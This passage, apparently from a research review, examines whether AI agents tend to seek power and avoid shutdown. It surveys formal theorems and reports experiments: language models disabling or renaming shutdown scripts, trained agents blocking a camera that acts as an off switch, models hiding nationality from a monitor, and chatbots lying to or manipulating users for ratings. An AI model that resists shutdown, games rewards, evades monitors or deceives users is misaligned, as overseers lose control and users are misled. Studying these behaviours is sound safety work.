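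Their main theorem concerns agents that maximize average reward. It compares sets of *recurrent* patterns, meaning states or loops of states in which an agent can remain forever. Suppose one set contains a copy of another with the states renamed, and neither set shares states with the patterns outside the two. Then ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions. Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit. If the agent could instead stay forever in any of several other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

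A second result covers every discount factor, but it requires the routes to match step by step. The hub example doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent reaches shutdown in one step and the rooms in two. Adding a corridor before the shutdown state would fix this. Even then, a myopic agent would choose each route half the time, since "at least as many" allows a tie. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that environments rarely have such exact symmetries.

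"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its main theorem to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps available thousands of patterns of states that the agent could repeat indefinitely. An agent that maximizes average reward therefore tends to avoid the ghosts, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's usual score.

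But every state in this model is a state of the game. The console's power switch isn't in it, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to protect the switch. Applied to chess positions, such a theorem could at most predict that a program would keep its options open on the board. The theorems assume rather than prove that an agent can affect the wider world, because whoever specifies the states decides whether they include the survival of the machine the agent runs on.

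### Utility over states, observations and actions

In posts from 2021, including *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, Alexander Turner asked what happens if utility depends on whole histories instead of states. Under most utility functions over histories of observations, the agent still does better by staying on. If the histories also include the agent's own actions, this tendency disappears.

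Suppose the agent has three buttons for its second move. In the hub, each button opens a different room. After shutdown, the buttons do nothing, but the model still records which one the agent pressed. Two of the rooms look identical to the agent's camera, and the agent assigns an independent random utility to each thing its utility function can distinguish.

| What the utility covers | Distinct results after shutdown | Distinct results after the hub | Shutdown is best for |
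|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| The observations | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| The actions and observations | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

Every row has the same world, horizon and search quality. In the last row, shutdown leaves the agent with as many possible histories as the hub does, so the hub is no more likely than shutdown to be optimal under a random utility function.

This last count is a little artificial, because it includes buttons "pressed" by a machine that is off. If the model records no actions after shutdown, there is one history with shutdown and three without, and the answer returns to 1/4. The more general point holds under either count. Rohin Shah observed in 2018 that even a robot that twitches forever maximizes *some* utility function over histories, namely one that rewards exactly those twitches. If a utility function can reward anything, we can predict almost nothing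 about what an agent will do from knowing that it maximizes utility.

An output objective, such as a SAT solver's, is a narrow case of utility over actions and observations. The theorems' count doesn't apply to it, because the solver's designers choose its goal instead of drawing it at random. The score they fix doesn't depend on how many things a running machine could do.

### Preferences about how things go

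Steven Byrnes based an argument for safer agents on a similar distinction in his 2021 essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. ("Corrigibility" is willingness to accept correction, including shutdown.) Some preferences concern only the state of the world at a future time, while others concern what happens before then or what the agent itself does. Byrnes accepted that an agent with preferences only about the distant future would tend to resist shutdown, and that a capable AI needs some preferences of this kind in order to plan. But it could also have other preferences, such as for people to remain in control, that could count against resisting.

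Adding a penalty to the hub example shows how this might work and where it might fail. Suppose the operators ask the agent to shut down, and it loses 5 points if it enters the hub anyway. If the agent spends 10 steps in its final state and collects that state's reward at each step, it shuts down for about 73% of reward functions, compared with 25% without the penalty, ignoring the hub's own reward. If it spends 100 steps there, the figure drops to about 30%. A fixed penalty matters less as the horizon grows, so a preference against resisting must either grow with the stakes or work as a rule that no amount of reward can outweigh.

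One objection to Byrnes is that preferences about how things go still concern the world. An agent that wants people to stay in control all year might gather resources to defeat anyone who threatens that control. Like other preferences, this one covers events in the world over a period of time, so it could also produce instrumental drives. A preference against refusing a shutdown request is narrower, because the agent can satisfy it without acquiring anything. Even so, an agent that loses points only after a request could keep them by preventing anyone from sending one.

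Another objection is that Byrnes misreads Yudkowsky as describing agents that care only about future states. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need that assumption. To achieve anything difficult, a planner whose utility covers whole histories must still find a sequence of actions that works, and its other preferences then restrict a search for ways to succeed. On this reading, the two disagree about whether such restrictions would keep working under strong search. The theorems can't settle that, because they average over preferences and don't examine how a particular combination behaves.

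### A world made of resources

Turner's theorems are about keeping options open, which is only loosely connected to collecting money or energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled resources directly. Their world consists of separate regions, one of which might be where people live. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and its share of resources in a region determines what it can do there. Actions can use up resources or produce more. Utility depends only on how each region ends up:

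*U* = *U*₁(final state of region 1) + … + *U*ₙ(final state of region *n*)

This is about as pure a case as possible of a world-state objective with a long horizon, in which the intermediate steps have no value in themselves.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region. If harvesting that region yields at least the resources it uses, and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes something from the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend this to an agent that cares about the region a little. It still harvests if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

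They illustrate the idea with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent's home region contains two 0s, a neighbouring region contains two 1s, and the agent wants 1s at home. Using only its own region, it can burn one 0 to flip the other and finish with a single 1. If it burns both of the neighbour's bits instead, it finishes with two. An agent will burn them if it is indifferent to the neighbour, or if it values each of the neighbour's 1s less than half as much as a 1 at home. If it values them more than half as much, it leaves them alone.

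Without the condition that resources must improve the result, the proof shows only that *some* optimal strategy harvests the region, and the agent might equally well follow one that doesn't. An agent gains nothing by taking more resources if it can already achieve the best possible outcome with those it has.

The model also leaves out computing power, the resource that would matter most to a solver, because its agent already knows the result of every strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal a drive to acquire it. They also say that their model treats self-preservation only crudely, by letting an agent lose its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states. The agent itself is not part of the world it acts on. They regard the model as support for Omohundro's argument about agents that maximize utility, and they name building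 less autonomous tools as one possible way to avoid the problem.

### Biases without guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly drawn desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if only one would bring her resources. Her desires can cover the choice itself, as in the last row of the table of utilities. For example, if she wants to calculate digits of pi, she may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to collect matter.

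For sequences of choices, however, Gallow agrees with Turner that random goals favour actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose a new prize is available each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is the best of the ten for only a tenth of possible desires, so Sia will usually wait. Gallow also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards keeping one's present desires.

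An agent can be biased towards later choices without having a drive to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. If the game allows up to ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, since she can stop before any one of the ten rounds or play them all. Only one plan avoids the gun altogether, so an agent equally likely to adopt any of the eleven would pull the trigger at least once with probability 10/11.

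Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries would let the agent do at least slightly better whatever its goals, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power because a living agent can often get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

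The ranking can fail when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the rest. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers the first position, because it can rule out the one it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

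He concludes that power is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every goal would then favour taking it, unless doing so required a very large sacrifice or the alternative was already very good. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, convergence is much less predictive. The hub example leaves out this condition, since entering the hub requires no sacrifice and carries no risk.

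Tarsney also considers agents with preferences about their own actions. If we know nothing about those preferences, an aversion to seeking power is as likely as an attraction to it, so he suspects the overall bias would remain. That is a fair reply about random agents, but it doesn't apply to Byrnes's proposal, in which designers deliberately build in the aversion.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

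Even if the theorems show that many agents would rather stay on, they fall far short of showing that those agents would take control from humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent is likely to pursue power, and that it is likely to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few of them rob banks, because they also care about other things.

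Turner and colleagues prove nothing about the third statement. They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet have a formal account of when seeking power disempowers other agents. Thorstad argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown belongs later in the argument. It would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to explaining why, since their agent does take the resources of regions it doesn't care about. Their result requires the agent to be powerful enough to gain more resources this way than it uses, and to care little enough about the people living there.

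Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. In his example, the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. In the hub example, replacing the one shutdown state with nine such states would make the harmless side best for three quarters of reward functions when the distant future dominates. If the theorems describe real agents, designers could make those agents safe by adding more harmless states. But if a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original count is also weak evidence that agents would avoid shutdown.

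I think the second half of this dilemma is the serious one. A defender can answer that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter for many goals, while nine ways of counting sheep do not. But this requires knowing something about the goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to require such knowledge.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped. That doesn't make the person's honesty a matter of luck, because nothing in their upbringing made the swap likely. Similarly, training may make some reward functions far more probable than their shuffled versions. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add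 that finding one without bad incentives may be hard.

Thorstad's evidence that training will produce good goals is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan when somebody describes one, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do with tools and a task of its own. Researchers have since tested that more directly.

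### Trained agents

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems beyond perfect optimizers, which nobody deploys, to *parametrically retargetable* decision-makers. Roughly, these are procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their settings. Many of them, including useful training processes, tend to seek power under most settings, and the share of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

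In the hub example, a long-horizon agent that takes its best option 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random between shutdown and the hub would shut down 30% of the time, not much more than the perfect optimizer's 25%. So the tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't require perfect optimization. It still depends on what the outcomes are, and a SAT solver returns only answers to formulas, no matter how easy it is to retarget.

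Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár deal with training more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that a trained agent has learned one of many goals consistent with the rewards it received. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Training rules out goals that conflict with those rewards, but the earlier counting argument still applies to states that training never covered.

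How much this matters depends on which rewards training has already fixed. Suppose training has fixed the agent's reward for shutting down at 0.9 and left the rewards of the three rooms random, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a long horizon, shutdown is best if all three rooms fall below 0.9, which happens 73% of the time. If the shutdown reward is fixed at 0.5 instead, shutdown is best 12.5% of the time. If it is 0.9 but there are thirty unfamiliar rooms, shutdown is best about 4% of the time. A strong learned preference for accepting shutdown can outweigh the greater number of other options, but a new environment with many more options can reverse the result.

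*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, by Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), examines whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. They proved that some kinds of agent, including nearly optimal ones, will still accept shutdown if the environments are similar enough by a suitable measure. They also found cases in which an arbitrarily small change produces an agent that never shuts down.

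## Training experiments that change what a learner is rewarded for

Theorems about trained agents rest on assumptions about the goals that training produces. Experimenters can study how training shapes behaviour more directly by training the same kind of learner twice, with different objectives or horizons, and comparing the results. If the learner and its search stay much the same, any difference in behaviour should come from the change in objective or horizon. Some of the experiments closest to this design come from research on *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject.

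### Selecting among short-sighted learners

A news recommender scored on predicting clicks becomes more accurate if the users who are hardest to predict stop visiting. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learners exploit their influence over such changes even though their loss counts only the current prediction.

In the first of two very small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers and tries to minimize its squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step instead of varying. Raising the second prediction to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected error but makes the next step easier. A learner that counts only its current error has no reason to do this.

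In the second test, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated last time** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Defected last time** | −1 | −1/2 |

Krueger and colleagues set a learner to maximize only its present reward in a game where defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating now but lowers the next reward by 1. Such a learner should defect, and it almost always did when it was trained by itself.

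They then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, an outer program compares their latest scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts their settings. With large populations, learners often made the high prediction in the first test despite the penalty, and often cooperated in the second.

The stated loss and rewards had not changed. Suppose one learner always cooperates and another always defects. After the first step, the cooperator earns 0 each time and the defector earns −1/2, so an outer program that compares only their latest rewards will copy the cooperator. This happens because each learner's reward depends partly on its own earlier moves, and the program compares learners after those moves have had their effect. A training process can therefore reward influence over later data even when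 the stated loss does not include it. Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariant training would rule out this kind of selection.

Better optimization of the stated reward can't explain the cooperation, because a learner better at maximizing its present reward would defect more reliably. In a control experiment, Krueger and colleagues used a different outer program, which maximized the learners' total reward over the last *T* steps. Cooperation appeared only when *T* was greater than 1, which suggests that the longer horizon caused it. Population-based training produced some cooperation even when it selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so its present reward is higher.

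The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer program. *Q-learning* estimates the average reward for each action. A learner that mostly repeats the same action usually sees cooperation paired with a reward of 0 and defection with −1/2, so its estimate for cooperating can stay as high as its estimate for defecting. This happened in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers gave the learner a specially chosen starting position and memory. Without these, it always learned to defect.

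Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners among several copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefits whichever learner arrives next. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer program, although small populations with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Because swapping changes who benefits from a learner's influence but not the learner's reward rule, this is good evidence that the benefit drove the behaviour.

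Context swapping failed in a simulated news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender was trained only to predict which article a user would choose. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the audience faster. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. The copies of the site drifted apart, so a recommender that had learned to serve one audience could be wrong about the next one after a swap. Krueger and colleagues had built the influence on users into the simulation, so they showed only that selection among learners can increase it.

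### Rewarding one step at a time

In Krueger's experiments, the outer program lengthened the horizon of a short-sighted learner. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, did the reverse and shortened the horizon of learners that would normally plan ahead. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose actions as follows:

ordinary: action = argmax over *a* of *r*(*s*, *a*) + E[ later rewards | *a* ]

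MONA: action = argmax over *a* of *r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*)

Here *r* is the immediate reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *A* is an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing its results. By Everitt and colleagues' path criterion, a MONA agent choosing its present action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer.

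Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. Two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. Both methods gave the same reward for each step, but ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

In the first setting, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The code earned a reward for each test it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The ordinarily trained model's code earned a higher reward than MONA's, but MONA's code performed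 better on tests the researchers had held back. The researchers ran each method ten times.

The prompt told the model to be a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution, because without this instruction the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues think the instruction affected what the model tried during training, though both methods used the same instruction.

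In the second setting, the model decided whether to accept loan applicants. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always right, while decisions based on cash flow were right only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model first summarized the application, and a monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The model then decided from the summary alone.

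Ordinary training raised the model's score above 0.4 with almost no penalties, because the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. The monitor may have mattered less than it seems, because when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded references to nationality in one experiment, the ordinarily trained model still hid them in the tone of its summaries.

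In the third setting, *Camera Dropbox*, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one box, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box earns as much as 100 steps lose, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that maximizes reward over the whole episode does better by blocking the camera.

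This puzzle is small enough to compute the best plan exactly, so Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon from 1 to 50 steps without making the search less accurate. With exact approval, an agent with a one-step horizon delivered one box as intended. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera more often. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. Longer horizons were also safe when blocking the camera took more boxes.

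Camera Dropbox comes closer than the other settings to testing self-preservation. The camera works like an off switch that stops the agent after its first delivery, and a long-horizon agent disables it for the same reason the earlier toy agent did. But the designers chose a single reward that the agent could increase by blocking the camera, so the puzzle doesn't show how many other goals would lead an agent to do the same.

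### Replication and cost

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on Camera Dropbox. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used their released data to check the comparison, then tested a version of MONA in which the approval was learned.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
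| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the original figures but don't come from a fresh training run. For the last row, Heath replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour or of a hack. The agent never hacked, but it rarely did the task either. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have taught it to do the task or to hack. The agent could hardly push a box into a hole, so it had little chance to cheat, and the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

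The original experiments partly address this worry by showing that MONA doesn't work only by preventing the agent from discovering the hack. Farquhar and colleagues started one set of runs from a network that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to deliver a single box instead.

In theory, MONA finds the best policy if the approval is perfect, and if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In practice, the agent can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. One of AlphaGo's most famous moves against the Go champion Lee Sedol baffled top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, and they don't recommend the method for current systems.

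MONA also can't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test. It doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid longer hacks either, because a move that gets a high reward now may happen to set up a hack later. Ngo objected in 2020 that a network trained myopically might still learn to do its own optimizing as it runs. This is similar to Hubinger and colleagues' worry about learned searches, and none of the three settings tests for it.

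Training with a longer horizon doesn't always teach agents the hack it rewards, either. In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some signalled their limits through their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues think problems with the training set-up were the most likely cause.

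### Influence with no later move

In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also kept the horizon at one step but made the score depend on an outcome. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that no longer learned, and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The learner soon began conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries again, and this affected the frozen model's decisions. The learner gained nothing from its own later moves, but its score depended on what another system did after reading its summary. A short horizon therefore prevented the hack only when the score didn't depend on the outcome, which is the best evidence in these experiments for separating reach from sequence.

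A chatbot scored by its users' reactions is in a similar position. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in conversations where the model gave only one or two replies. After each round, they trained the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations and avoid the lowest-rated ones. Before this training, the main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, behaved well apart from some of its advice about risky actions.

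Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to get better ratings in all four settings:

- When users with problems such as addiction wanted encouragement to continue, the model encouraged them.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed even with extreme views.
- When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of going.
- When users were unsure about doing something risky, such as gambling, it played down the dangers and made them more likely to do it.

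The most informative comparison is between users of the same model. In one version of the counselling setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Its general ability was the same in both cases, so the difference came from which replies each group rewarded.

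Attempts to remove the behaviour had mixed results. In the counselling setting, adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch. Replies that spared the user from hearing about the error still got higher ratings.

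These experiments used simulated users, which affects what they show about reach. A simulated user is a program that reads a reply and returns a rating, so in the one-reply settings the score is technically a function of the input and the output. A model could do well by learning which sentences the program rates highly, without changing anybody's mind. The setting about risky actions is a better test because the simulated user chooses an action, and the later rating depends partly on the result. In that setting, the model received more reward by changing the user's decision. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic, since users who chose the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings.

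The experiments support the claim that scoring a single reply by the reader's reaction can produce manipulation. But manipulating a user is different from self-preservation, and models that gave only one or two replies had almost no later moves to protect. The absence of self-preservation is therefore not evidence about whether the same models would resist shutdown in a longer task.

### Strength and resources

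None of the three studies cleanly varied the learner's strength while holding its objective fixed. In Krueger's simulated news site, recommenders with population-based training changed their users less than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, but more when accuracy was above 60%. This hints that strength matters once a system can influence the world, but the researchers didn't assign the recommenders' accuracy levels. Making an audience more uniform also makes it easier to predict, so the change in users could have caused the high accuracy as well as resulted from it.

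Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They tuned these models' training less carefully than the main model's, so we can't learn much about the effect of strength by comparing the results. They also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training. If they are right, the optimizer was too weak to take advantage of the longer horizon, and the result is poor evidence that the length of the horizon doesn't matter.

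These studies provide even less evidence about resources, because no learner could accumulate money or computing power and use it later. Krueger's cooperating learners came closest. Each made a small investment by giving up a reward of 1/2 at one step to gain 1 at the next. But this investment helps only under one reward rule, whereas the classic argument is about resources that help with almost any goal.

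Camera Dropbox could provide a cleaner test. Researchers could limit how many plans the agent examines and gradually raise the limit. They would do this once with a reward for the whole episode and once with a one-step horizon and exact approval. If search strength matters only when the objective gives the agent something to gain from continuing, better search should lead to more camera-blocking with the whole-episode reward and more single deliveries with the one-step horizon. Adding a tool that takes several steps to collect but speeds up every later delivery would extend the test to resources. Repeating it with many rewards would show whether the agent collects the tool under only a few of them or under most.

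## Tests of language models given tools and tasks

A language model answers a prompt by producing text, so on its own it is a single-shot system. If a surrounding program runs the commands in that text and feeds the results back as the next prompt, the same model becomes a sequential agent that can read files, send emails and change settings. Language models therefore seem well suited to testing whether instrumental drives come from this loop.

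These tests are limited because the objectives of language models are unknown. In the MONA experiments, the researchers wrote the reward and knew what it measured. A commercial language model first learns to predict human text, then learns from people's ratings and from rewards for completed tasks, and the prompt gives it a further goal. Nobody can work out from this history what the finished model optimizes, if it optimizes anything. Tests can show when a model behaves as a world-state optimizer would, but researchers can't hold its objective fixed while they run them.

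The most direct test would give one model the same task with and without the loop. No published study appears to have done this. One difficulty is that a model without tools can't disable a shutdown script, so its failure to do so would be uninformative. A fairer version would describe the whole situation in one prompt and ask for a complete list of commands, which the experimenters would then run. The list could still disable the script, even though the model would take no further action after writing it. If models disabled the script equally often with and without the loop, the loop would not be the cause.

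Existing studies keep the model in a tool-use loop and vary other things, such as its instructions, the threat it faces or how useful a forbidden act would be.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a script shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design.

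1. A model works through a list of maths problems and runs a command to fetch each new one.
2. Partway through, a message warns that the next use of the command will start a script that shuts the model down.
3. The model counts as resisting if it manages to answer later problems anyway.

Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three that Thorstad calls the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

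Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction mattered more. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they ran several versions of a similar task on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each. The model had to submit its answers at the end, so an earlier shutdown would stop it from finishing. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command that would shut it down.

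| Version of the task | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning partway through, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the model submits its answers | 100% |

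In many of the other 93% of runs in the first row, Gemini tried to submit its answers early or save its results rather than resist being shut down. But even in the second version, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run. When it failed to comply in that version, it always mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping its progress in its written reasoning. In 89% of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

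With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarified prompts had not eliminated resistance, and when the DeepMind team tried them in its version of the task, they worked less well than the team's prompts. Small changes in wording therefore had large effects. The team concluded that the task is too noisy to reveal a mild preference for survival, if the models have one.

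The last row of the table comes closest to a test of the horizon. The model and its tools are the same as in the first row, but the task is over, so an agent whose only goal is to finish the maths has no reason to avoid shutdown. The toy agent likewise had no reason to disable an off switch that came too late to matter. However, moving the shutdown to the end also removes the conflict between two instructions, so the result fits the DeepMind explanation just as well. The result is still evidence against a general tendency to keep running regardless of the task.

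### Narrow and general reasons to stay on

Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about what it had shown. One commenter argued that the models may well have recognized that avoiding shutdown was useful, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. A developer can add an instruction for each bad behaviour it thinks of, but an instruction about shutdown won't stop a model from taking other unwelcome steps that are useful for its task. The commenter expected this instrumental reasoning to get stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

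One investigator replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model avoids shutdown only while shutdown would stop it from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought instruction-following and the narrow kind were enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that he had only ever meant the narrow kind, since a goal is convergent because the same reasoning works for many tasks.

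The commenter is right that in the classic argument, Omohundro's chess robot guards its power supply only so that it can keep playing chess. Compliance with shutdown after a task is finished is therefore no evidence against instrumental convergence. But a model's reason for resisting shutdown matters for predicting its behaviour. If it resists only to finish its task, it should accept shutdown between tasks, and how much it resists should depend on how much of the task remains. None of these experiments varied the amount of remaining work in small steps, which would be an easy way to test this.

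### Thorstad's assessment

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He denies that this gives much support to a stronger claim, that future models will resist shutdown when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons:

- The models in Palisade's experiment were doing maths problems, which could not cause serious harm.
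- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from Grok 4.
- The DeepMind team eliminated the resistance it saw by making the instructions clearer still.

The first reason is the strongest. A model that ignores a script so that it can finish some sums might well stop if a person explained that it was about to kill somebody. The second is somewhat weaker now that other researchers have tested more tasks. The third is fair only for the versions with an instruction to comply, because without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

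Thorstad explains the effect of the instructions with an example about his dog. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it if Thorstad asks. A model could similarly prefer to keep running unless somebody has objected, in which case it would prefer to stop. This is close to Byrnes's idea that an agent can have preferences about how things go as well as where they end up. The Palisade figures fit this explanation well for GPT-5 and o3, but much less well for Grok 4.

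He also criticizes Krakovna and Kramár's theorem about trained agents, which treats every reward function consistent with training as equally likely. Somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because it is new. Language models also generalize from familiar cases to new ones, so a model that has learned to accept shutdown in many settings should usually accept it in a new one. This is a good objection to the assumption of equal likelihood, though Grok 4's results show that a model may not generalize as its users expect from a plain request to comply.

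The cause of the resistance matters because preventing it can make agents perform less well. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently while having no preference between longer and shorter episodes. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its own operation. Thorstad objects that more time is often useful. He gives the example of a two-step episode in which pressing a button adds three more steps, enough to collect an extra coin. The trained agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. He argues that this loss may not be justified if clear instructions already prevent most resistance.

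### Blackmail to prevent a shutdown

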